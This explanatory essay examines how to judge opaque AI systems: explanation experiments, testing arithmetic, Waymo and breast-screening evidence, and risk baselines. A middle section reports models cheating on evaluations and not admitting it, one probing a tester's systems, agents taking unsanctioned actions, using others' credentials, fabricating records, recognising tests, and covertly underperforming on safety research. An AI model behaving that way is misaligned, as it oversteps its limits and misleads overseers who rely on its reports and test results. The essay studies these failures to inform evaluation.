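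| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The biased model lowered clinicians' performance by 11.3 points, and explanations recovered about 2.3 of those points. The 95% confidence interval for that recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have been fairly useful or slightly harmful. Even with them, clinicians did about 9 points worse than they had alone.

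This result concerns explanations of opaque models, and it fits Rudin's criticism of them. She objects that a common kind, which highlights the part of an image a network relied on, doesn't show what the network did with that part. In one of her examples, the highlighting looks essentially the same whether it is supposed to explain the label "husky" or the label "flute". A model that was interpretable from the start might have done better in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, but they did not test one.

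Favourable results can depend on which cases the researchers used. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers included only cases where the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that made clinicians accept all of the AI's advice would also have scored well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted that explanations in earlier studies had improved results only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team. People in those studies could have improved by deferring to the AI, without learning to tell its good answers from its bad ones.

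Sometimes an explanation adds little to the benefit of an AI's prediction. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was too small to distinguish from chance.

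### Who should have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the typical spread of results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23), and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

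The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. For fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Doctors may therefore be poorly placed to correct a system that their hospital bought because it outperforms them.

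Practice with feedback may help people use explanations. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 papers and noted whether participants learned the right answer after each case. In experiments with explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (g = 0.3), but the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, which includes zero. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so some other difference between the experiments could explain the result. If feedback is what matters, explanations should help most in jobs where mistakes show up quickly, and less in jobs like radiology, where a doctor may not learn for a year that she missed a tumour.

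### When a language model explains itself

In most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people chose among fixed options. A language model can write several fluent paragraphs supporting its answer, and these may be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a test of this with people who could not check the answers themselves. Different groups saw different kinds of support. The model's written working and the explanations it produced afterwards both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. This is a problem for anyone relying on users to catch errors, because the explanations raise trust without helping people decide when to trust. People may also misread the working, as *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) reports.

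Links to sources gave better results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), they made people rely less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones. Contradictions within an explanation also helped, because readers took them as a sign that the answer was unreliable. But junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also notes that few people in such studies inspected the evidence behind the links. If people are reassured mostly by the presence of a link, the benefit could disappear once models attach a plausible link to every answer.

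A source link lets a user check an answer without knowing how the model produced it, but it doesn't make the model more interpretable. A pharmacist who opens the official leaflet for a medicine can catch a chatbot's mistake even if the chatbot's explanation of how it reached its answer is false.

### Accuracy and interpretability in medicine

In medicine, some people think it would be wrong to prefer an interpretable system if it is less accurate. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) reports that the philosopher Alex John London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". A less accurate system will misdiagnose more patients, and London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and are still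 unsure how lithium steadies mood. A citizens' jury study gives London's view some support, since its participants were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, while a model's accuracy may depend on details of the place where its developers tested it. Rudin describes a neural network for detecting pneumonia that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which identifies the type of machine and is not direct evidence about the patient's lungs. Such a model could do well in tests and then fail in a hospital with different equipment. This doesn't defeat London's argument, since drugs also work differently in different patients, but "proven accuracy" has to mean accuracy in the hospital that will use the system.

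Other defenders of opaque systems say that human reasoning is opaque too. People are often wrong about why they made a decision and invent reasons afterwards. A doctor who says that a rash made her suspect measles may really have been influenced by the patient she saw an hour earlier. It would be inconsistent, they argue, to accept her judgement but reject a more accurate machine only because nobody can see how it works.

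I find this a convincing reason not to ban opaque systems, and Hatherley and colleagues also treat it as a powerful objection to a ban. It is a much weaker reason to be indifferent between an opaque system and an interpretable one.

When a doctor gives a reason for a decision, even one she made up afterwards, a colleague can check it against the patient. Doctors also have long experience with the mistakes of tired or overconfident colleagues, and much less with those of neural networks.

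Hatherley and colleagues reply to London that a diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it properly. Clinicians may ignore an accurate system because they don't understand it. Some pathologists want an AI only to point out suspicious areas for them to examine, so they care more about why it picked an area than about its accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that a less accurate but interpretable system may sometimes leave patients better off. Citing Rudin, they also doubt that hospitals have to give up much accuracy to get an interpretable system.

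A calculation shows what the two sides would have to measure. Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that doctors correct, and f the share of right outputs that they wrongly overturn. The share of patients who end up with a wrong diagnosis is then

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose an opaque system is wrong for 5% of patients and an interpretable one for 8%, and that doctors correct far more errors when they can follow the reasoning. For 1,000 patients, with invented figures:

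| | Opaque system | Interpretable system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 80 |
| Errors that doctors correct | 10 (20%) | 48 (60%) |
| Right outputs that doctors overturn | 19 (2%) | 18 (2%) |
| Wrong diagnoses in the end | 59 | 50 |

In this example, the less accurate but interpretable system leaves fewer patients with a wrong diagnosis, as Hatherley and colleagues say it might. But if doctors corrected only 30% of its errors, it would leave 74 patients with a wrong diagnosis, and London would be right to prefer the more accurate system. The two systems leave the same number of patients misdiagnosed when doctors correct about half of the interpretable system's errors.

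How often doctors use each system can reverse the result again. Suppose they correct only 30% of the interpretable system's errors but consult it for 90% of patients, compared with 60% for the opaque one. If doctors working alone misdiagnose 150 patients in 1,000, doctors with the interpretable system would misdiagnose about 82, and those with the opaque one about 95.

The experiments so far support London's view on the correction of errors, since explanations did little to help clinicians resist a biased model. They don't show how often doctors would choose to use each system, because the researchers showed the AI's output to everyone assigned to see it. A hospital could learn more by randomly assigning teams to one system or the other, leaving them free to ignore it, and tracking their patients' outcomes.

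### When an interpretable alternative lowers risk

The case for a readable system is strongest when it is as accurate as the opaque one on the buyer's own data and someone has the time and authority to act on what it reveals. That can be someone other than the person making each decision. An engineer who saw a pneumonia model relying on the word "portable" could fix the model before it was used on patients, and a defendant could point out a wrong entry on his form. A small loss of accuracy can also be worth accepting if tests with deliberately wrong outputs show that people catch enough additional errors to make up for it.

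Interpretability does not change outcomes if nobody uses it. A bank's readable scorecard for loan applications prevents mistaken refusals only if staff review its rules or applicants can appeal. Even with review, a reviewer who has ten seconds per case is unlikely to make much difference.

The risk goes up when a buyer accepts a less accurate system and the people overseeing it don't catch the extra errors. It can also go up with no change in accuracy, if a convincing explanation leads people to drop their own checks or leads a manager to decide that a second opinion is no longer necessary. A hospital that relied on explanations to protect its patients from Jabbour and colleagues' biased model would have been better off without AI.

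For most work that needs a general-purpose language model, no interpretable substitute is good enough, so the buyer must choose between an opaque system, a narrower tool and doing without. The model's account of its own reasoning should count for little in that choice until someone has tested whether such accounts help users reject wrong answers.

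## Gathering evidence of safety without seeing inside the system

A buyer who has found no good interpretable substitute can still judge an opaque system by its behaviour. For example, a hospital can count the tumours that a scan-reading system misses without knowing how the system works. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how rare the harm is.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

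(1 − p)ⁿ

A tester who has seen no failures can ask how high p would have to be before a clean record became surprising, with only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than one in twenty.

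| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester who wanted to rule out a failure rate of one in a million would now need 4.7 million trials. A system that fails exactly once in a million uses has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To have an 80% chance, it would need to fail only about once in 13 million uses. For many systems that are safe enough, testers will therefore never be able to prove it this way.

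The rule holds only if the trials are independent, the conditions match those of real use, and the system stays the same throughout. Suppose a tester takes 3,000 questions about medicines and rewords each one a thousand times. A chatbot that gets one wording right will probably get the others right too, so the three million trials may provide little more evidence than 3,000 independent ones. In that case, the bound is closer to one in a thousand than one in a million.

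A clean record in one hospital may not carry over to another where conditions differ, as with the pneumonia model described earlier. The count of trials also has to restart when the system changes. If a chatbot fails on trial two million and its developer retrains it, the retraining may have fixed that failure and caused another, and the earlier trials tested a different model.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

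*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, worked out what this meant for ordinary software. The usual target for a failure that could bring down an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this target takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 342,000 years for one computer or 342 years for a thousand running continuously.

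Butler and Finelli also examined the obvious ways around the problem. One is to track the failure rate as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the curve, but they found that this also needed far too much testing. Another is to have separate teams write two programs for the same job, so that the aircraft is in danger only if both fail at once. If each program fails about once in 32,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. Each program would then need only about 95,000 hours of testing without a failure. But Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment could show that the failures are independent at such low rates. In experiments that had tested for independence, programs written separately failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

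Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for T hours without failing. Suppose the person began with no opinion and gave every failure rate equal weight. After T clean hours, the weight on a rate λ has shrunk in proportion to e^(−λT), and averaging over all the rates gives

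chance that the next t hours are also clean = T / (T + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, an observer would need to have watched it run for 99,000 hours without a failure.

Claiming much more reliability than a test shows requires good reason to trust the system before the test began. For ordinary software, that reason might be a very simple design or a proof that the program does what it should. The developer of a large neural network has neither. So the lack of an interpretability guarantee matters little when testing alone can show that the system meets the required failure rate, but a great deal when it can't.

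Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover it. To estimate the fleet's own death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to see almost a hundred deaths, which at the human rate would take about 8.8 billion miles.

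### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271 million miles by the end of June 2026, almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. That total is the sum of the figures Waymo gives for Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened.

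The 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Three crashes are too few to estimate the reduction precisely. If the human figure is exact, the data are compatible with a true reduction between 85%, which would still be a large improvement, and 99%.

The choice of comparison could make Waymo's cars look safer than they are, and Waymo has addressed some of the ways this could happen. It compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, and counts every crash regardless of fault (Waymo, 2026). Waymo also says its human benchmarks cover surface streets, which excludes motorways. But some human drivers have old cars without automatic braking, and an insurance study covering 25.3 million Waymo miles tested whether that explained the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability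 Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars. Property damage claims were 88% and 86% lower. Having newer cars therefore accounts for very little of Waymo's advantage.

The evidence is only partly independent. Waymo publishes the comparison itself and bases it largely on its own research. But that research has been peer-reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, and the company has to report its crashes to federal safety authorities, as Quartz (2026) notes.

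Outsiders can also use those federal reports to check some safety claims without knowing how far anyone drove. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS means automated driving system) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human driving. If driverless cars are especially good at avoiding intersection crashes, those should make up a smaller share of their crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The mix is consistent with Waymo's earlier finding, over 56.7 million miles, that its largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. But the mix alone can't show whether total crashes per mile fell.

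The record is still too short to judge deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles requires that nobody dies in any crash involving the cars, whoever caused it. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The injury figures are good indirect evidence, because a fleet with so few serious injuries would be unlikely to have an unusual number of deaths. They are weaker evidence about a rare fault that kills people without first causing a series of lesser crashes.

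A system with a good average safety record can still have a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. Crash statistics would not have revealed this, since the cars hadn't hit any children. People found the fault from outside the system, by watching how the cars drove.

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software, so the newest version has a much shorter record than the fleet. All the miles come from mapped city streets during a few years of mostly normal conditions. The record contains no test of whether an earthquake would confuse every car in San Francisco at once.

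### The MASAI breast-screening trial

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the AI, which leaves much less room to dispute whether the comparison is fair. The MASAI trial in Sweden, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, an opaque commercial AI system gave each scan a risk score and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read each low-scoring scan and two read each high-scoring one. This reduced the number of readings by 44%.

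The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers found between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Some grew after the screening, and the radiologists missed others. Jessie Gommers, Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the result in *The Lancet* in 2026.

| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
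| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the AI narrowly met their standard.

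This is strong evidence about the usual outcome of screening. The trial tested the whole procedure on real patients, including how radiologists responded to the AI's advice, which Jabbour and colleagues' experiment with written cases couldn't do. Researchers could learn that women were probably no worse off with the AI without understanding how it worked.

The trial provides much less evidence about rare failures. Suppose the system gave a low score to every scan from women with an unusual type of implant, which one woman in 50,000 had. The AI group would have included about one such woman, and she would probably not have had cancer. More generally, if a type of failure never occurred among the 53,043 women, the rule of three only gives an upper limit of about one in 17,700 for its rate.

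The trial also tested one product, in one region of Sweden, with radiologists who could overrule it. A hospital that installs a newer version, or buys a different type of X-ray machine, is relying on a judgement that the change doesn't matter. It can check this by continuing to count missed cancers, but it would notice a large problem only after some women had been harmed. Rare side effects of many medical products are normally found this way.

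### Why the method breaks down for general-purpose models

Waymo can count miles driven and the MASAI trial could count women screened, but it is much less clear what to count for a general-purpose model that both writes contracts and runs a company's servers. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that it can't test a model in every environment it might encounter and has to rely on tests in narrower settings. A sample of today's uses also doesn't represent the new uses people will soon invent.

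Some users also look for failures on purpose. The rule of three assumes that failures occur by chance, but an attacker chooses the prompts most likely to cause one. Even if a model gives dangerous advice in response to only one ordinary question in ten million, that low rate doesn't stop someone from trying clever prompts until one works and then posting it.

Another assumption is so obvious in the earlier cases that nobody needs to state it, which is that the system does the task it has been set. A car doesn't look for a way to make the mileage counter say it has arrived. Models that carry out long tasks on a computer sometimes do something of the sort. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on models that it had asked to break into simulated computer systems while keeping within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts a run as cheating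 if the model did something that was out of scope or that the rules forbade. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. Each model had 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, and all five cheated or tried to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to break the rules |
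|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The behaviour was common enough for outside testing to measure it well in a few hundred runs, without anyone looking inside the models. If a sixth model had completed 475 runs without cheating, AISI could have concluded that its cheating rate on such tasks was probably below 0.6%. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a developer trains its models, which suggests that developers can reduce it.

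However, the result gives reason to doubt other tests. A model that uses a forbidden shortcut may appear to have solved a problem that it can't solve, so its score overstates its ability. AISI reads transcripts by hand to prevent this and believes that no undetected cheating has affected its published results, but it says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another testing organisation. The rates in the table are lower bounds, because another AI system counted the cases and may have missed some.

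The models' answers and written working were both unreliable evidence of cheating. When AISI asked the models about the cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. The written working contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no working at all for the relevant step in 87% of its cases. AISI does not assume that the models meant to deceive, and some may have misunderstood the rules. In either case, a tester who relies on a model's own account will undercount the cheating.

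Testing can itself be dangerous. A setup mistake made one AISI test impossible to solve, and the model was so persistent that it tried to get into AISI's own systems through the open internet. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against weaker defences. Later that month, agents in another AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

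### When a model recognises the test

A model has evaluation awareness when it detects that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did a crude version of this by detecting emissions tests and turning up the pollution controls. Engineers deliberately wrote that software to do so, but a language model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it.

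AI models can often tell when they are being tested. In 2025, researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. The models also tended to mislabel real interactions as tests.

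A model's ability to recognise a test would matter little if it behaved the same way in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examines whether six of OpenAI's models behave differently in the two settings. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether an agent respects warnings it comes across during a long task, then compared the results with similar moments in anonymised records of people using Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

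Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models mentioned in their written working that they might be in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. All six behaved worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The usual fear is the reverse, that a model will behave well while people are watching and badly afterwards.

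The explanation seems to be what the models inferred about the test's purpose. When a model correctly inferred that it was supposed to respect warnings, it did so in 61.3% of runs. The success rate was only 22.8% when a model inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material it was reading, presumably because it mistook the genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this directly. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

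This small study covers one test and six models from one company, and the matching between test cases and real ones is approximate. The figures also count only suspicions that a model put into words, as Exame (2026) points out, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic similarly acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that its own models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

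Still, the study shows that neither good nor bad test results can be taken at face value. A developer who used this test to estimate the failure rate in real use could be off by more than 30 percentage points, and running the test more times would not reduce that error. Such a test can give a buyer some help in choosing between two models, even if it can't predict how often either will fail, because OpenAI found that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use.

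The more worrying possibility is a model that behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. Let s be the share of tests that it recognises. Only the other (1 − s) × n trials reveal anything about how it behaves in real use, so after n clean trials the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − s) × n)

If s were 83.7%, the highest rate in OpenAI's test, three million clean trials would count as about 489,000, and the bound would be one in 163,000. If the model recognised 99% of tests, the bound would be one in 10,000. If it recognised all of them, the tester would learn nothing about real use from any number of trials. Because s includes tests the model recognises without admitting it, nobody knows which of these calculations to use.

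More realistic tests would lower s. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a simulated AI company to test whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants. The models did little better than chance when asked to tell these simulations from records of real deployment, so recognition isn't inevitable. But OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. As Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Testers will therefore have to keep improving their simulations to learn as much from them as they do now.

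### Watching the system in real use

Real use avoids the problem of artificial tests and provides a huge number of trials. A chatbot that answers ten million questions a day reaches three million in about seven hours. But somebody has to notice the failures. A wrong dose in an otherwise sensible answer is much easier to miss than a car crash, and nobody can read ten million answers a day.

Companies use other AI systems to monitor for failures. If a monitor catches a share d of failures, then n uses without an alarm put an upper bound of 3/(d × n) on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. Catching half the failures instead of all of them doubles the number of uses needed for the same bound, which is easy to reach when there are millions of uses every day.

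However, d depends on the kind of failure. In one AISI simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written working, Exame reports. OpenAI's documents do not give the number of records or explain why the extra information made things worse. A plausible account of why an action was fine may have persuaded the monitor. AISI also points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to pairs of supposedly independent programs.

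For a failure that nobody has anticipated, d may be close to zero. OpenAI's researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra adding needless steps and abandoning working solutions when it helped with safety research. Their monitors had not flagged most of these sessions as misbehaviour. The researchers then gave the model matched programming tasks that differed only in their description, as Zvi recounts in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. It completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as work on making models more capable. One of the researchers, Marcus Williams, thinks the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse openly, and sees no evidence of a strategy. The researchers detected the behaviour without seeing inside the model, but only because someone became suspicious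 and designed the right comparison.

OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to hunt for failures in its models. The agents have found models using other people's credentials to finish a task, and making up replacement records without telling the user. This is a good way to discover faults, but it can't supply a failure rate, because the agents look for the worst cases rather than typical ones. If the agents find nothing, they may have looked in the wrong place.

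### Which harms people can bound from outside

Testing a system without seeing inside it works well for harms that are fairly common, easy to recognise and produced by ordinary use. A hospital that wants a language model to translate appointment letters can have staff check 3,000 translations of letters chosen at random from its real ones. If they find no serious mistakes, the rate of such mistakes is probably below one in a thousand. The hospital can repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model. It doesn't need an interpretability guarantee for this, and insisting on one would leave patients with letters they can't read.

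The same approach can work for quite serious harms when each event is separate and reliably counted, which is why Waymo's record on injuries is convincing. Gathering the evidence takes longer, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many people would have been harmed without the system.

Testing can't put a useful bound on the rate of a harm that must be so rare that no one could run enough trials to measure it. Ruling out a fault that might disable a power grid once in ten thousand days of operation would take about 82 years of running without a failure, and even that rate may be too high. A failure rate from ordinary use also can't bound the harm from attackers, because they don't choose their prompts at random. If a model detects tests and behaves differently in them, extra trials may be worthless.

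These difficulties tend to occur together. People want to give the most capable models the widest permissions, attackers most want to misuse them, and these models are the best at detecting tests. A clean test record for such a model is consistent with either very low risk or a serious hidden fault, so a buyer who treats it as proof of safety is assuming that no such fault exists.

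## Choosing what the system is compared with

The claim that an AI system is "safer than the alternative" has no meaning until someone names the alternative. Suppose a hospital knows from thorough testing that a chatbot gives 40 seriously wrong answers per million questions about medicines. The hospital still can't tell whether the chatbot would make patients safer unless it knows how often they get such answers now. The chatbot would lower the rate if it is currently 100 per million, but raise it if it is currently 20.

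The 40 wrong answers are the chatbot's *absolute risk*, the total before anything is subtracted. The marginal risk is what remains after subtracting the risk of a *baseline*, the situation chosen for comparison. Changing the baseline can turn an increase in risk into a decrease, even if the chatbot stays the same.

### One chatbot against four baselines

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, describe four baselines for judging an AI model. With invented figures, the hospital's chatbot gets these results:

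| Baseline | Wrong answers per million | Marginal risk of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance: a pharmacist | 20 | +20 |
| The world before modern AI: leaflets and a search engine | 100 | −60 |
| The developer's previous model | 60 | −20 |
| A competitor's model | 30 | +10 |

All four results are correct, so it would be truthful for the developer to advertise its chatbot as safer than a search engine and for the competitor to warn customers that the same chatbot is riskier than the other one on the market.

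Human performance is the natural baseline when a system takes over a person's work, which is why Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. But the result depends on which person is chosen, since an experienced pharmacist makes fewer mistakes than a trainee at the end of a night shift. For a patient at three in the morning, the alternative to the system may be no pharmacist at all.

The developer's previous model is the right baseline for a hospital that already uses it and must decide whether to install the update. It is a poor baseline for deciding whether to use the chatbot at all, because the comparison leaves out any hidden fault that both versions share. If both would give the same deadly advice about a rare drug, the comparison would show no added risk from that advice.

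To work out how deployment changes the total risk, the hospital has to ask what its patients would do without the chatbot. Suppose half would use the competitor's chatbot, 30% would use a search engine and 20% would ask a pharmacist. They would then get

0.5 × 30 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 49

wrong answers per million, so the hospital's chatbot would spare them nine. A year later the competitor's chatbot has become so popular that 80% would use it, and the other 20% would ask a pharmacist. The baseline is now 28 and the hospital's chatbot would add 12 wrong answers per million, although it is exactly as good as before. Both calculations assume that patients ask the same number of questions either way. An easy chatbot may lead them to ask many more.

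### Why people measure risk this way

Marginal risk is often much easier to measure than absolute risk. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MARIA* that an organisation replacing an old process often doesn't know how many mistakes the old process made. The right answers may arrive years later, cost too much to find or never become known.

An AI system can be compared with people without counting all the mistakes either makes. Suppose a tax office has its clerks and a new program each sort the same 10,000 returns into "suspicious" and "fine", and they agree on 9,800. On those returns they are either both right or both wrong, so auditors need to investigate only the other 200 to find out which made fewer mistakes. If the program was right about 120 of those and the clerks about 80, the program made 40 fewer mistakes. But this method can't detect mistakes that both make. If the clerks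 and the program both missed a new type of fraud in 500 returns, the office would learn nothing about it.

The other argument for marginal risk is that it keeps precautions in proportion. A chatbot that refuses to explain chemistry found in school textbooks frustrates students and barely hinders a poisoner. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, therefore reserves its members' special safety frameworks for models that create more danger than existing tools such as search engines.

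*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not usually for dangers that AI creates, such as systems that escape human control. Power companies suffer cyberattacks whether or not anyone releases a new model, so no model would be acceptable if it were blamed for every attack. If a danger did not exist before AI, there is no earlier risk to subtract.

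That paper adds that people should state the increase as an amount, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, saying the chatbot makes "twice as many errors as a pharmacist" could mean 20 extra wrong answers per million or 20,000.

### Before or after modern AI

The choice of baseline matters even more for the most dangerous abilities of AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available.

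Suppose the yearly chance of a serious attack on a country's water supply was 1% with the technology of 2023, is 4% with the models now on the market, and would be 4.2% if a company released one more. (These figures are invented too.) The new model adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk when compared with the post-AI baseline, but compared with the pre-AI baseline, the risk would be 3.2 points higher, or more than four times what it was.

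Both figures are needed because they inform different decisions. A company deciding whether to release its own system needs the 0.2 points, since the other 3 will be there whatever it does. A government deciding whether the country needs new defences or laws needs the total of 3.2. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent in saying which kind of baseline they used, so a reader who sees "small marginal risk" in a company's report may not know which figure it refers to. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about what contributes to the risk, and prepare to reduce the total by the time it becomes unacceptable.

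The Frontier Model Forum objects that a baseline fixed in 2023 could hold back a careful company while less careful ones carry on, and that it ignores changes unrelated to AI. If criminals had since found a new way into water systems without using AI, a comparison with 2023 could wrongly attribute their attacks to the newest model. This is a good reason to correct a fixed baseline for such changes, but a weak reason to move it whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

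### How small increases add up

A moving baseline can hide a large rise in risk. Suppose a developer accepts any release that is at most 5% riskier than the one before. After ten releases that each use the whole allowance, the risk is

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the original, a rise of about 63%. The developer kept to its rule every time. After fifteen releases the risk has more than doubled, and with several developers making such allowances the total can rise faster still. If the developer had instead allowed 5% above a fixed starting point, it would have had to stop at the second release, which brings the rise to 10.25%.

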